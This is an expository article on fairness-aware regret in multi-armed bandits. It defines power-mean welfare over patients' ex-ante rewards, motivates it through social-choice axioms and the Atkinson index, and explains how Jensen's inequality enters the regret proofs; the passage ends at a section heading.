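# Power-mean welfare in multi-armed bandits: fairness across rounds and its regret guarantees

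## The bandit problem and what average regret overlooks

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm picks one of several options each round, without knowing their average payoffs, and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and a gambler deciding which machine to play next. Researchers normally judge such algorithms by the average payoff they collect, which makes sense when all the payoffs go to one gambler. But when each round serves a different person, the average can be high even if the people who came first were treated very poorly. Starting with *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a line of work has therefore replaced the ordinary average with a power mean, a kind of average that can give more weight to the people served worst.

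### A trial with k treatments

Clinical trials were the original motivation for bandit problems. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the subject to a 1933 paper by Thompson, who wanted to know which of several available treatments for a disease the next patient should get.

In the idealised version, a doctor has k treatments for T patients. The doctor gives each patient one treatment and records how well it worked, as a number between 0 and 1, before the next patient arrives. The doctor never learns how the other treatments would have worked for that patient. Each treatment is an arm, each patient a round, the recorded number a reward, and T the horizon. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) makes the problem "stochastic" by also assuming that patients come independently from one fixed population,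 so each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The mean reward of arm i is μ_i, and the largest of the k means is μ*. A doctor who knew the means would give every patient a treatment with mean reward μ*.

The arm I_t that patient t receives depends on the outcomes of the earlier patients, and those are partly luck. Averaging over that luck gives the ex-ante reward of patient t, m_t = E[μ_{I_t}], which is the prospect patient t faces before the trial begins. Take two treatments with means 0.7 and 0.5. If there is a 90% chance that patient 40 will get the better one, then m_40 = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. Average regret is the gap between the best mean and the arithmetic mean of these prospects:

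average regret = μ* − (1/T)(m_1 + m_2 + … + m_T)

Textbooks often use T times this quantity, called the cumulative regret, or pseudo-regret in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi. At a minimum, an algorithm's average regret should tend to zero as T grows.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) observed in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* that no actual clinical trial had yet used a bandit rule. In their simulations, such rules gave more patients the better treatments but left the trial with low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real difference between treatments.

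### Exploration and the confidence margin

Villar and colleagues describe a conflict between finding the best treatment and treating the patients in the trial as well as possible, two goals that can look complementary. Finding the best treatment (exploration) requires giving some patients other treatments. Relying on the treatment that looks best so far (exploitation) risks settling on the wrong one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates this risk with two arms. Arm 1 always yields a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 yields 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy algorithm tries each arm once and from then on picks whichever has the higher observed average. With probability 1/4, the single trial of arm 2 yields 0, and the algorithm never tries it again. Each later round then yields 1/4 less than arm 2 would on average,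 so the average regret stays at 1/16 or more however long the run.

One solution is to try every arm a fixed number of times and then commit to the one that looks best. Slivkins calls this Explore-first and shows that its average regret falls at order (k log T / T)^(1/3) when the length of the exploration phase is well chosen. A faster rate is possible, because Explore-first spends as many exploration rounds on an obviously bad arm as on a close contender. To do better, an algorithm needs some measure of how reliable its estimates are so far.

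Hoeffding's inequality supplies one. If n independent draws from an arm with mean μ lie between 0 and 1 and have average x, then for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|x − μ| ≤ √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

Quadrupling the number of patients on a treatment halves the uncertainty. The logarithm grows with the confidence required, and δ must be very small because the estimates have to hold throughout the run. Slivkins takes δ = 2/T⁴, which turns the right-hand side into √(2 log T / n). With T = 10,000, that is 0.43 after 100 patients on a treatment and 0.14 after 1,000.

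The inequality does not apply directly, because the number of times an arm is pulled can depend on its earlier rewards. An algorithm might, for instance, pull an arm a third time only if the first two rewards were 0. Given that three pulls took place, the rewards are then no longer independent draws. Slivkins handles this by imagining a tape for each arm with T rewards already written on it, where the j-th pull reveals the j-th entry. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first j entries for every fixed j. There are only kT such initial segments, so the probability that the estimate fails on any of them is at most kT × 2/T⁴, which is no more than 2/T² if k ≤ T. The good event is that none fails, and the rest of the proof assumes it. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) separates the average from the sample size in much the same way and obtains a margin of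 √(3 ln t / (2n)) in round t. Textbooks use different constants for a margin of the same order, √(log T / n).

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds this margin to what the data show. After one pull of each arm, it picks in every round the arm with the largest index:

index of arm i = (observed average of arm i) + √(2 log T / n_i)

where n_i is the number of pulls of arm i so far. An arm can have a high index because it has paid well or because few patients have tried it, and either is a reason to pick it. Suppose that in a trial with T = 10,000 the first treatment has an average of 0.70 over 800 patients and the second an average of 0.50 over 140. The indices are 0.70 + 0.152 = 0.852 and 0.50 + 0.363 = 0.863, so the next patient gets the second treatment, although it looks clearly worse.

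### The rate √(k/T)

To see why this rule has low average regret, assume the good event and suppose the rule picks a suboptimal arm i. The best arm's observed average lies within one margin of its mean, so its index is at least μ*. The rule picked arm i, so arm i's index is also at least μ*. But that index is at most μ_i plus two margins, so μ* − μ_i ≤ 2√(2 log T / n_i). Each pull of a suboptimal arm therefore adds at most twice the arm's current margin to the regret. Over N pulls of one arm, these bounds add up to a multiple of 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is less than 2√N. When k arms share T pulls, the sum of the square roots of their pull counts is at most √(kT), which it reaches when every arm gets T/k pulls. Total regret is therefore at most of order √(kT log T), and average regret at most of order √(k log T / T).

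The logarithm is an artefact of the method. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Audibert and Bubeck removed it in 2009 with a modified rule called MOSS, whose worst-case average regret is of order √(k/T).

No algorithm can improve on that rate. The proof in Slivkins uses a family of problems in which every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one special arm that does so with probability (1 + ε)/2. It takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls of an arm to tell whether it is the special one. If ε is about √(k/T), then 1/ε² is about T/k, so checking all k arms would take about T pulls, which is the whole horizon. On at least one problem in the family, the algorithm must therefore pull other arms in a constant fraction of the rounds. Each of those rounds loses ε/2 in expected reward, so the average regret is of order √(k/T).

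This is a worst-case bound, and the worst-case means become harder to tell apart as T grows. If the means stay fixed instead, UCB does much better. Rearranging the inequality for a single pull shows that UCB pulls an arm whose mean is Δ below μ* at most about 8 log T / Δ² times, so average regret eventually falls at order log T / T.

### What happens to the first patients

The problem is therefore close to solved by the standard measure, average regret. But average regret depends on the prospects m_1, …, m_T only through their sum. The sum is the same whichever patients bear the losses, and whether a hundred patients lose 0.01 each or one patient loses 1.

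Suppose a trial has two treatments and 10,000 patients. The first 100 patients get a treatment that never works, and the other 9,900 get one that always works. Average regret is 0.01. The benchmark √(k/T) is 0.014, so, ignoring constants, this trial meets the best guarantee any algorithm can give in general. But an average regret of √(k/T) allows about √(kT) patients to have no chance of success. With two treatments, that is 141 people in a trial of 10,000 and 1,414 in a trial of a million. As T grows, the share of patients who may fare this badly goes to zero, but their number rises. Barman and colleagues object that total welfare can be high even when the drugs were tested inconsiderately on an initial set of patients.

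Learning algorithms tend to incur most of their losses early, when they have the least information. Slivkins remarks that Explore-first's performance in the exploration phase is "just *terrible*". UCB's early losses are milder, but they are still heavier than its later ones. In the trial with means 0.7 and 0.5 and T = 10,000, if the observed averages equaled the true means, about 35 of the first 100 patients would get the worse treatment, as would about 150 of the first 1,000 but under 2% of the remaining 9,000. The average regret of the whole trial would be only 0.006. With more treatments, some of them useless, the early rounds can be far worse, and Barman and colleagues show that plain UCB has no meaningful guarantee under their fairer measure.

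Simple regret, an older alternative to average regret, does not help here because it does not count the rewards received during exploration. It is μ* minus the mean of the one arm that the algorithm recommends when exploration is over. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain when each measure fits. In a trial for a severe disease, patients are treated while the treatments are being tested, and a wrong treatment can do serious harm, so losses during the trial must count. Simple regret suits a cosmetics firm that tests several formulas for a cream before putting one on sale, because the firm cares about the product it sells.

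Pursuing a good final choice can make the test phase worse. Bubeck and colleagues proved that an algorithm with a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret must have a larger simple regret on some problems. With three or more arms, the simple regret of an algorithm that explores as little as UCB shrinks at best polynomially with the number of rounds. It shrinks exponentially under uniform exploration, which pulls the worst arm as often as the best.

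One could instead bound the expected loss in every round. Slivkins sets this as an exercise for Successive Elimination, an algorithm that cycles through the arms and drops one as soon as its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. The expected loss in round t is at most of order √(k/t), up to powers of log T, so it is small late in the run. The bound gives no useful guarantee for roughly the first k patients, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

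Whether this is a defect depends on who receives the rewards. The mathematics of a bandit does not require a different person in each of the T rounds. Slivkins's opening examples include a shop that quotes a price to each new customer and an investor who picks a stock every morning. The investor's good days can make up for the bad ones, so the average is a reasonable summary. But a patient who got a useless drug in week one gains nothing when other patients are cured in week fifty. Treating each round as a distinct person with a separate claim is thus a modelling choice, which Barman and colleagues make explicitly for patients and for the users and advertisers of online services. *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) makes it for households in a government solar programme, each of which receives one of k panel technologies and should not fare badly merely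 for having joined early. Both papers assess how person t fares by the ex-ante reward m_t, so the person's actual outcome may still be bad by chance.

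## The power mean as a measure of welfare

When every round serves a different person, the ex-ante rewards m_1, …, m_T form a distribution of prospects, much like a distribution of incomes. A measure of welfare has to turn that distribution into one number. The power mean does this with an exponent p. For any p other than 0,

M_p = ( (m_1^p + m_2^p + … + m_T^p) / T )^(1/p)

The power mean raises each prospect to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. A negative p turns small prospects into large numbers, which then dominate the average. At p = −2, for instance, a prospect of 0.1 becomes 100 and a prospect of 0.9 becomes 1.23.

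The formula is undefined at p = 0, so M_0 is defined as its limit as p approaches 0, which is the geometric mean. Each term m_t^p equals e^(p log m_t), which is close to 1 + p log m_t when p is near 0. The average of the T terms is then about 1 + pL, where L is the average of the logarithms. Raising this to the power 1/p gives (1 + pL)^(1/p), which tends to e^L = (m_1 m_2 … m_T)^(1/T).

As p tends to −∞, M_p tends to the smallest prospect, m_min. To see this, let q = −p. The sum of the terms m_t^(−q) is at least its largest term, m_min^(−q), and at most T times that term. Hence

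m_min ≤ M_{−q} ≤ T^(1/q) × m_min

and T^(1/q) tends to 1 as q grows. The right-hand inequality also appears in work on negative exponents by Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*. They set M_{−q} to 0 whenever some m_t is 0, which agrees with the limit as that prospect shrinks. The geometric mean behaves the same way, because one zero factor makes the whole product zero.

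### Regret against the best mean

Replacing the arithmetic mean in average regret with a power mean gives

p-mean regret = μ* − M_p

Barman and colleagues introduced the case p = 0 and called it Nash regret, because economists call the geometric mean of people's utilities Nash social welfare. Krishna and colleagues extended the definition to other values of p.

The benchmark is μ* for every p. Someone who knew the means would pull the best arm in every round, so all T prospects would equal μ*, and so would their power mean. No algorithm can do better, since no prospect exceeds μ* and raising a prospect never lowers M_p. The fairest policy is therefore also the most efficient when the means are known, and any conflict between the two goals comes from having to learn the means.

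An example run has 1,000 rounds and μ* = 0.9, with 100 people who have a prospect of 0.1 and 900 who have a prospect of 0.9. The two groups' shares of the population, 0.1 and 0.9, happen to equal their prospects. In the calculations below, each share is written before the prospect, except at p = 0, where the share is the exponent.

| p | Calculation | Welfare M_p | Regret μ* − M_p |
|---|---|---|---|
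| 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| −1 | (0.1/0.1 + 0.9/0.9)^(−1) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −2 | (0.1/0.1² + 0.9/0.9²)^(−1/2) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| −∞ | smallest prospect | 0.10 | 0.80 |

M_p never falls as p rises, so lowering p never reduces the regret. Here the same run is nearly optimal when measured at p = 1 but poor at p = −2.

### Five axioms and what they imply

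Many other formulas also lie between the average and the minimum. The argument for the power mean comes from social choice theory, where axioms state what a reasonable ranking of outcomes must look like. A standard textbook treatment, by Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, concerns rankings of profiles, a profile being a list with one utility level per person. In a bandit the utilities are the prospects. Suppose that they are all positive and that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. The axioms are then:

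- Symmetry. Rearranging the prospects among the people leaves a profile equally good. In a bandit, it makes no difference whether the 100 badly served people come first or last.
- Monotonicity. Raising one person's prospect while the others stay the same makes the profile better.
- Independence of unconcerned people. If someone has the same prospect in two profiles, the ranking of those profiles does not depend on what that prospect is.
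- Scale invariance. Multiplying every prospect in two profiles by the same positive number does not change which profile is better.
- The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. Suppose one person's prospect rises and a better-off person's falls by the same amount, and both end up strictly between the two original values. The profile does not become worse.

By a theorem of Debreu and Gorman, a continuous ranking that satisfies independence of unconcerned people must rank profiles by a sum, g(m_1) + … + g(m_T). Symmetry makes g the same for everyone, and monotonicity makes it increasing.

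Scale invariance then fixes the shape of g. Assume for simplicity that g has a derivative g′. For two people with prospects a and b, the ratio g′(a)/g′(b) is the loss to the second person, per unit of gain to the first, that leaves welfare unchanged when both changes are small. If rescaling never changes the ranking, this ratio must be the same at λa and λb for every λ. So g′(λa)/g′(a) depends only on λ, and g′(z) must be proportional to a power of z, say z^(p−1). Integrating gives g(z) = z^p/p, or log z when p = 0. The sum of g over all the people ranks profiles exactly as M_p does.

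Up to this point p can be any real number. Now move an amount δ from a person with prospect b to someone with a lower prospect a. At δ = 0, the total g(a + δ) + g(b − δ) changes at the rate

g′(a) − g′(b) = a^(p−1) − b^(p−1)

This is positive if p < 1, zero if p = 1 and negative if p > 1, so the transfer principle requires p ≤ 1. This condition is also sufficient, because the second derivative of g, (p − 1)z^(p−2), is never positive when p ≤ 1. The function g is then concave, so moving two values closer together while keeping their sum fixed never lowers the total of g. With p = 2, inequality raises the example run's welfare to 0.85, above its average of 0.82.

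Differentiating M_p itself shows how strongly each p favours the badly served:

∂M_p/∂m_t = (1/T) × (M_p/m_t)^(1−p)

Therefore, a small gain for a person at level a counts (b/a)^(1−p) times as much as the same gain for a person at level b. In the example, b/a is 9, so the factor is 1 at p = 1, 9 at p = 0, 81 at p = −1 and 729 at p = −2.

The five axioms determine only how welfare ranks profiles, but regret subtracts welfare from a reward, so welfare must be in the same units as reward. The sum of the logarithms ranks profiles just as the geometric mean does, but it is not in those units and cannot meaningfully be subtracted from μ*. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) therefore adds the requirements that multiplying every utility by a constant multiplies welfare by that constant, and that welfare is 1 when everyone has utility 1. Only the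 power means satisfy these along with the other axioms. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) derives the same family from weaker assumptions, replacing the transfer principle with the condition that some transfer from the best-off group to the worst-off does no harm.

### What singles out the geometric mean

Barman and colleagues justify choosing p = 0 by noting that the geometric mean satisfies symmetry, independence of unconcerned people, scale invariance and the transfer principle. If scale invariance means invariance to a common change of scale, as it does above, the power mean has all four properties for every p ≤ 1, so they aren't enough to justify choosing 0 over the other values.

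Moulin's argument for the geometric mean is that it is the only power mean whose ranking stays the same when each person's utility is rescaled separately. Multiplying one person's utility by 5 in every profile multiplies every product of utilities by 5, so their order doesn't change. In his example, a group of people share a radio and each like one station. Maximising the product of their utilities gives each station airtime in proportion to its number of fans, however much they say they enjoy it. If the radio's manager instead maximised total utility, listeners could gain by exaggerating their enjoyment, and if the manager maximised the lowest utility, they could gain by understating it.

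This advantage matters when rewards are subjective ratings without a common unit. It matters less in a trial that records the same clinical outcome for every patient. The definition of regret already assumes a common unit, since it compares everyone's prospect with the same μ*.

Other arguments for p = 0 come from bargaining and fair division. Sarkar and colleagues trace the Nash objective to Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, where the agreed outcome maximises the product of the parties' gains. Cousins (2023) notes that some later authors, including Kaneko and Nakamura in 1979, derived the geometric mean from variants of the independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom. Under this axiom, roughly, removing options nobody chose should not change the choice. In Cousins's framework the axiom amounts to two conditions. Welfare must tend to zero when any one person's utility does, which requires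 p ≤ 0, and it must grow without limit when any one person's utility does, which requires p ≥ 0.

The geometric mean also has a fairness property in the division of indivisible goods. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, by Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, considers rules that maximise a sum of some function of people's utilities. It cites an earlier result that, of these rules, only the Nash rule, which maximises the geometric mean, guarantees "envy-freeness up to one good". This means that nobody prefers another person's bundle once a suitable item is removed from it. A bandit gives each person a single arm, so there are no bundles to compare, and the result does little to support p = 0 here.

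### The same family in economics and in networks

Economists who study income inequality use the same family under another name. Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018), in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, credit Atkinson's 1970 paper with making clear that no index of inequality is purely statistical, since different indices give more weight to the top, middle or bottom of the distribution. Atkinson made this judgement about weights explicit in an inequality-aversion parameter, usually written ε.

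As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, the Atkinson index is the proportional gap between average income and the "equally distributed equivalent" income. This is the income that would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution if everyone had it. M_p is the equally distributed equivalent of the prospects in a bandit run. In the example at p = −1, a population in which everyone had a prospect of 0.50 would be exactly as well off as the actual one. Cousins (2021) writes the index as

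A_ε = 1 − M_{1−ε}/M_1

so the change of parameter is ε = 1 − p. Rearranging shows what p-mean regret is made of:

p-mean regret = average regret + M_1 × A_{1−p}

The first term is the loss in the average, and the second is the loss from spreading the prospects unequally. In the example at p = 0, the Atkinson index is 0.12 and the regret is 0.18, of which 0.08 comes from the lower average and 0.10 from inequality. At p = −1, the index is 0.39 and the regret is 0.40, of which 0.32 comes from inequality.

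Network engineers face a similar problem when they divide capacity among users. Under α-fairness, they choose the data rates x_i that maximise the sum of x_i^(1−α)/(1−α), or of log x_i when α = 1. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this family is equivalent to the power means up to a monotone transformation. The parameters are related by α = 1 − p, so α equals Atkinson's ε. Setting α = 0 maximises total throughput, and α = 1, known as proportional fairness, maximises the geometric mean. As α grows, the allocation approaches max-min fairness, which gives priority to the user with the lowest rate.

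### The meaning of zero

The arithmetic mean and the minimum make sense for any real numbers, but the power means between them require nonnegative prospects. At p = 1/2, the formula uses square roots, and negative numbers have no real square root. At p = 0, it uses the product of the prospects, so two people with prospects of −0.5 get the same welfare as two people with 0.5. At p = −1, lowering a person's prospect below zero can raise the mean. If 999 people have a prospect of 0.9 and one has 0.01, the mean is 0.83. If that one person's prospect falls to −0.01, the mean rises to 0.99, which is higher than anyone's prospect.

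Adding a constant to every reward would make all the numbers positive, but it can also change the ranking of runs. If all 1,000 people in a second run have a prospect of 0.75, that run is better than the example run at p = 0, with 0.75 against 0.72. Adding 1 to every reward, as if the clinic had scored its results from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, reverses the order, because the second run then has 1.75 and the example run 1.80. The Nash regret of the example run also falls from 0.18 to 0.10, although no patient is better off. With 10 added it is 0.083, hardly more than the average regret.

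This happens because the weights depend on ratios. The better prospect was 9 times as large as the worse one before adding 10, but only 1.08 times as large afterwards. Cousins (2021) states that, for every fixed p, M_p minus the constant tends to the arithmetic mean of the original values as the constant grows, so the concern for fairness vanishes in the limit.

Moulin runs into the same difficulty in choosing a site for a facility along a street, where each resident's utility falls with distance from the facility. Maximising the product of utilities requires a zero point for each resident. Utility could be 1 minus the distance, on a street of length 1, or it could be how much closer the facility is than the worst site for that resident. The site that maximises the product depends heavily on this choice, but the median resident's home maximises total utility in both cases.

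Sarkar and colleagues assume that no arm has a negative mean and that the best mean is positive. They defend this with the example of clinical trials, where earlier screening has established that the treatments are safe and the task is to find the best one. The assumption is only about averages, so a treatment may still harm some patients.

This defence is strongest when the alternative is no treatment, because zero then means that the drug does nothing on average. Often, though, patients would otherwise receive an established drug, and the natural zero is that drug's effect. Safety screening cannot guarantee that every new treatment does at least as well, since that is what the trial is meant to find out.

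A different family, from one of Moulin's exercises, avoids the problem by ranking profiles by −(e^(−q m_1) + … + e^(−q m_T)) for some positive q. This formula allows negative prospects, and adding a constant to every prospect multiplies all the terms by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. However, for a fixed q, the ranking depends on scale, so recording rewards as percentages instead of fractions can change which profile is better. Among rankings based on a sum over people, only the plain sum is unaffected by either adding a constant or rescaling.

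### Choosing p

Cousins (2023) argues that mathematics alone cannot single out one notion of fairness, because people's values differ, but offers stronger axioms that narrow the choice. One says that raising a person's utility must always raise welfare, even when somebody has utility zero. It implies p > 0 and so excludes the geometric mean. A rival axiom, the "zero barrier", requires welfare to tend to zero when any one person's utility does, and it holds only if p ≤ 0. When someone has utility zero, welfare is therefore zero under p ≤ 0 whatever happens to everyone else, while under p > 0 it still depends on the other people's utilities.

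In practice, the boundary at p = 0 is less sharp than these axioms suggest. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a prospect of one in a million and everyone else has 0.9. The geometric mean is 0.89, and it drops to zero only if that one prospect is exactly zero. At p = −1, welfare is 0.001. In a large trial, then, Nash welfare can be high even when a few people have almost hopeless prospects.

Economists sometimes measure a person's aversion to inequality with Okun's leaky bucket, a thought experiment in which part of a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is lost on the way. They ask how much can be lost before the transfer stops being worthwhile. A small transfer from someone at b to someone at a raises the power mean as long as more than a fraction (a/b)^(1−p) arrives. If b = 0.9 and a = 0.1, a person who insists that at least half must arrive has a p of about 0.68. The required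 fraction is 1/9 at p = 0 and 1/81 at p = −1. The designer of a trial could ask the equivalent question of how many later patients may each lose 0.01 so that one early patient gains 0.01.

The choice of p also depends on the kind of good. Moulin finds total utility more appealing for locating a swimming pool, where distance is a matter of taste, and the egalitarian solution more appealing for a post office or a police station, which meets a basic need. By that reasoning, a drug trial calls for a lower p than a test of website layouts.

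But one of Moulin's own examples supports using the sum. Five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one. Choosing a boat at random would give everyone an equal chance of survival, yet Moulin finds it compelling to go to the boat with the most people. If the reward in a trial is survival, the sum of the prospects is the expected number of survivors. In the comparison above, the geometric mean ranks a run with 750 expected survivors ahead of one with 820. Anyone who agrees with Moulin about the boats has a reason to object to that ranking.

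The need to learn also limits how low p can go. Suppose one arm has mean 1 and the other has mean 0, and the algorithm does not know which is which. In at least one of the two possible arrangements, the first person's prospect is at most 1/2, so regret measured by the minimum is at least 1/2 for every T. Regret also fails to vanish if p becomes very negative too quickly as T grows. With q = 2 log₂ T, the factor T^(1/q) in the earlier inequality equals √2, so welfare is at most 0.71 and regret is at least 0.29 for every T.

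Sometimes the choice of p doesn't affect which of two runs ranks higher. Brandolini and colleagues describe a test from Atkinson's paper, based on Lorenz curves, that shows when all standard inequality indices agree on which of two income distributions is more unequal. A similar test works for bandit runs. If, for every j, the j lowest prospects in one run add up to at least as much as the j lowest in the other, that run has at least as high a power mean for every p ≤ 1. Neither the example run nor the equal run meets this condition. The prospects of the 100 worst-served people total 10 in the example run and 75 in the equal run, but the totals for all 1,000 people are 820 and 750. Which run has the higher power mean therefore depends on whether p is above or below about 0.19.

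## Where the expectation is taken, and how Jensen's inequality enters

Nash regret first averages each person's reward over the randomness of the run, which gives the prospects m_1, …, m_T, and then takes the geometric mean of these prospects. Reversing the order gives a different measure of welfare, which starts from the arms people actually received in a run and averages over the randomness last. Jensen's inequality shows which of the two welfare values is larger. It also appears in most proofs about p-mean regret, where it serves several purposes.

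The inequality compares a function of an average with the average of the function. A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with 1/x for positive x. For a convex f and a random quantity X,

f(E[X]) ≤ E[f(X)]

For a concave function, such as √x or log x, the line never rises above the graph and the inequality reverses. Suppose X is 1 or 0.01 with equal probability, so E[X] = 0.505. 1/E[X] is 1.98, but the average of 1/X is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. With the square root, √E[X] is 0.71 and the average of √X is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55.

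### Why the power mean rises with p

To compare two power means of the same prospects, pick a round uniformly at random and let X be m_t^p for that round. The luck of the run plays no part here, because the prospects are fixed numbers. Suppose 0 < p < r. The function x^(r/p) is convex, because its exponent is above 1, so Jensen's inequality gives

(average of m_t^p)^(r/p) ≤ average of m_t^r

Taking the r-th root of both sides gives M_p ≤ M_r. If p is negative and r is positive, x^(r/p) is still convex, so the same steps work. If both are negative, the function is concave, which reverses Jensen's inequality, but the final root has a negative exponent and reverses it again. Applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm covers the case where p or r is 0. Setting p = 0 and r = 1 shows that the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean.

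Lower bounds on regret need this direction of the inequality. For p ≤ 1, M_p is at most M_1, so p-mean regret is at least average regret. Every algorithm has an average regret of order √(k/T) on some problem, so its p-mean regret on that problem is at least as large. Barman and colleagues use this argument for Nash regret, and Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury (2025) extend it to every p ≤ 1 in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*. But the resulting bound does not account for how unequally the losses are distributed, and Sarkar and colleagues proved in *Price of Fairness in Bandits* that it is too low for p below −1.

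Since M_p is at least M_0 when p is positive, any upper bound on Nash regret also holds for p-mean regret for every p between 0 and 1. Sarkar and colleagues (2025) use this to get their result for positive p without a separate analysis.

### From prospects to counts of pulls

The next use of Jensen's inequality does concern the luck of the run. In any one run, person t receives some arm I_t with mean μ_{I_t}, and the geometric mean of these T means measures the welfare of that run. Its expected value is never more than the ex-ante welfare:

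E[ (μ_{I_1} × … × μ_{I_T})^(1/T) ] ≤ (m_1 × … × m_T)^(1/T)

This is Jensen's inequality for a function of T variables, since the geometric mean is jointly concave. It also follows from the comparison of means above. If every m_t is positive, the welfare of a run divided by the ex-ante welfare is the geometric mean of the T ratios μ_{I_t}/m_t, which is at most their arithmetic mean. Each ratio has expectation 1, so their arithmetic mean does too, and the expected value of the quotient is at most 1.

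An upper bound on Nash regret requires a lower bound on the right-hand side, and the prospects there are awkward to handle. The value of m_t depends on the probability of each arm in round t, which depends on every history that could have come before. Confidence intervals give a different kind of information. They show that, on the good event, an arm with many pulls under an optimistic rule must have a mean close to μ*. The left-hand side suits this information, because the welfare of a run depends only on the number of pulls n_i of each arm:

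(μ_{I_1} × … × μ_{I_T})^(1/T) = μ_1^(n_1/T) × … × μ_k^(n_k/T)

If 9,800 of 10,000 people receive an arm with mean 0.9 and the other 200 receive an arm with mean 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.889, regardless of which people are in the 200. So a proof can bound how many people receive each arm, deduce that the expected welfare of a run is high, and conclude that the ex-ante welfare is at least as high. Welfare cannot be negative, so leaving out runs outside the good event can only lower the expected welfare, and by very little when the good event is nearly certain.

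Barman and colleagues apply this step only to the rounds after an opening phase of uniform exploration. During that phase, each person has a 1/k chance of getting the best arm, so every prospect is at least μ*/k and the proof can use the prospects directly. Jensen's inequality would give a useless bound there if some arm had mean zero, because almost every run would include a pull of that arm, which would make the product for the run zero even though every prospect is at least μ*/k.

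### Negative exponents

When p = −q is negative, high welfare means a low average of m_t^(−q), so a regret guarantee needs an upper bound on that average. The function x^(−q) is convex, which gives the right direction:

m_t^(−q) = (E[μ_{I_t}])^(−q) ≤ E[ μ_{I_t}^(−q) ]

When the right-hand side is summed over the rounds of a run, the result again depends on the run only through the pull counts, because the n_i pulls of arm i contribute n_i × μ_i^(−q). Krishna and colleagues use this inequality for negative p. For p between 0 and 1, they instead need a lower bound on the average of m_t^p, which follows from the concavity of x^p.

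With a negative exponent, it matters whether the proof restricts to the good event before or after this step. Suppose T = 10,000 and the good event fails with probability 2/T = 0.0002. In some late round, the person receives an arm with mean 0.9 on the good event and one with mean 0.000001 otherwise. The prospect m_t is then 0.8998, and 1/m_t is 1.11. But the average of 1/μ_{I_t} is about 201, because 1/μ_{I_t} is a million when the good event fails, which adds 200 to the average.

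Krishna and colleagues apply the inequality first, so their proof has to allow for this term. It contains a quantity of order 1/(T μ_min^q), where μ_min is the smallest mean of any arm, and is therefore useful only if every arm has a mean well above zero. The 2025 paper by Sarkar and colleagues avoids the assumption by changing the order. If G is the good event, then

m_t ≥ P(G) × E[μ_{I_t} | G]

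because rewards on the bad event are at worst zero on average. Applying convexity to the conditional expectation then involves only the arms that the algorithm pulls when G holds. In the example, this gives the bound 1/(0.9998 × 0.9) = 1.11, which is exact to that precision.

### Two algorithms with the same prospects

In these proofs, the analyst switches the order of averaging for convenience and accepts the resulting loss. But this loss can be very large, which raises the question of which order gives the better measure of welfare.

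Suppose two arms have means 1 and 0.01, and two algorithms choose between them without learning from the rewards. One tosses a fair coin before the first round and gives everyone the arm the coin selects. The other tosses a new fair coin for each person. Under both, each person's expected reward is m_t = 0.505, so ex-ante welfare is 0.505 for every p.

The algorithms differ in the geometric mean within a run. With a single toss, everyone receives the same arm, so the geometric mean is 1 or 0.01, and its expected value is again 0.505. With a toss every round, about half the people in a long run receive each arm, so the geometric mean approaches √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1. Its expected value is 0.30 for two people, 0.13 for ten and 0.103 for a hundred. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the two algorithms compare as follows.

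| Measure of welfare | One toss for the whole run | A toss every round |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the prospects | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Expected geometric mean of a run | 0.505 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean reached in at least 90% of runs | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The ex-ante measure does not distinguish the algorithms, because it depends only on each person's own expected reward. When the coin is tossed every round, half the people receive an arm a hundred times worse than the one the other half receive, but the ex-ante score does not change. A defender of the measure can reply that the lottery was fair because everyone had the same chance.

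The expected geometric mean of a run reflects this inequality, but it takes an ordinary arithmetic average over runs, so it gives no weight to aversion to risk between runs. It gives the single toss five times the score of the repeated toss, although the single toss has an even chance of serving everyone badly. If the means are chances of survival in a trial with 10,000 patients, the single toss saves either all of them or about 100, while the repeated toss saves about 5,050 almost every time. The expected number of survivors is the same, but many people would choose the repeated toss to avoid the possible disaster. The measure in the last row of the table accounts for that preference and ranks the repeated toss higher.

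At p = 1, the expected arithmetic mean of a run equals the arithmetic mean of the prospects, so researchers studying average regret never had to choose between them. The gap between the two widens as p falls. For the repeated toss, the long-run power mean within a run is 0.505 at p = 1, 0.10 at p = 0 and 0.02 at p = −1.

### The variants from 2022 and the case for trajectories

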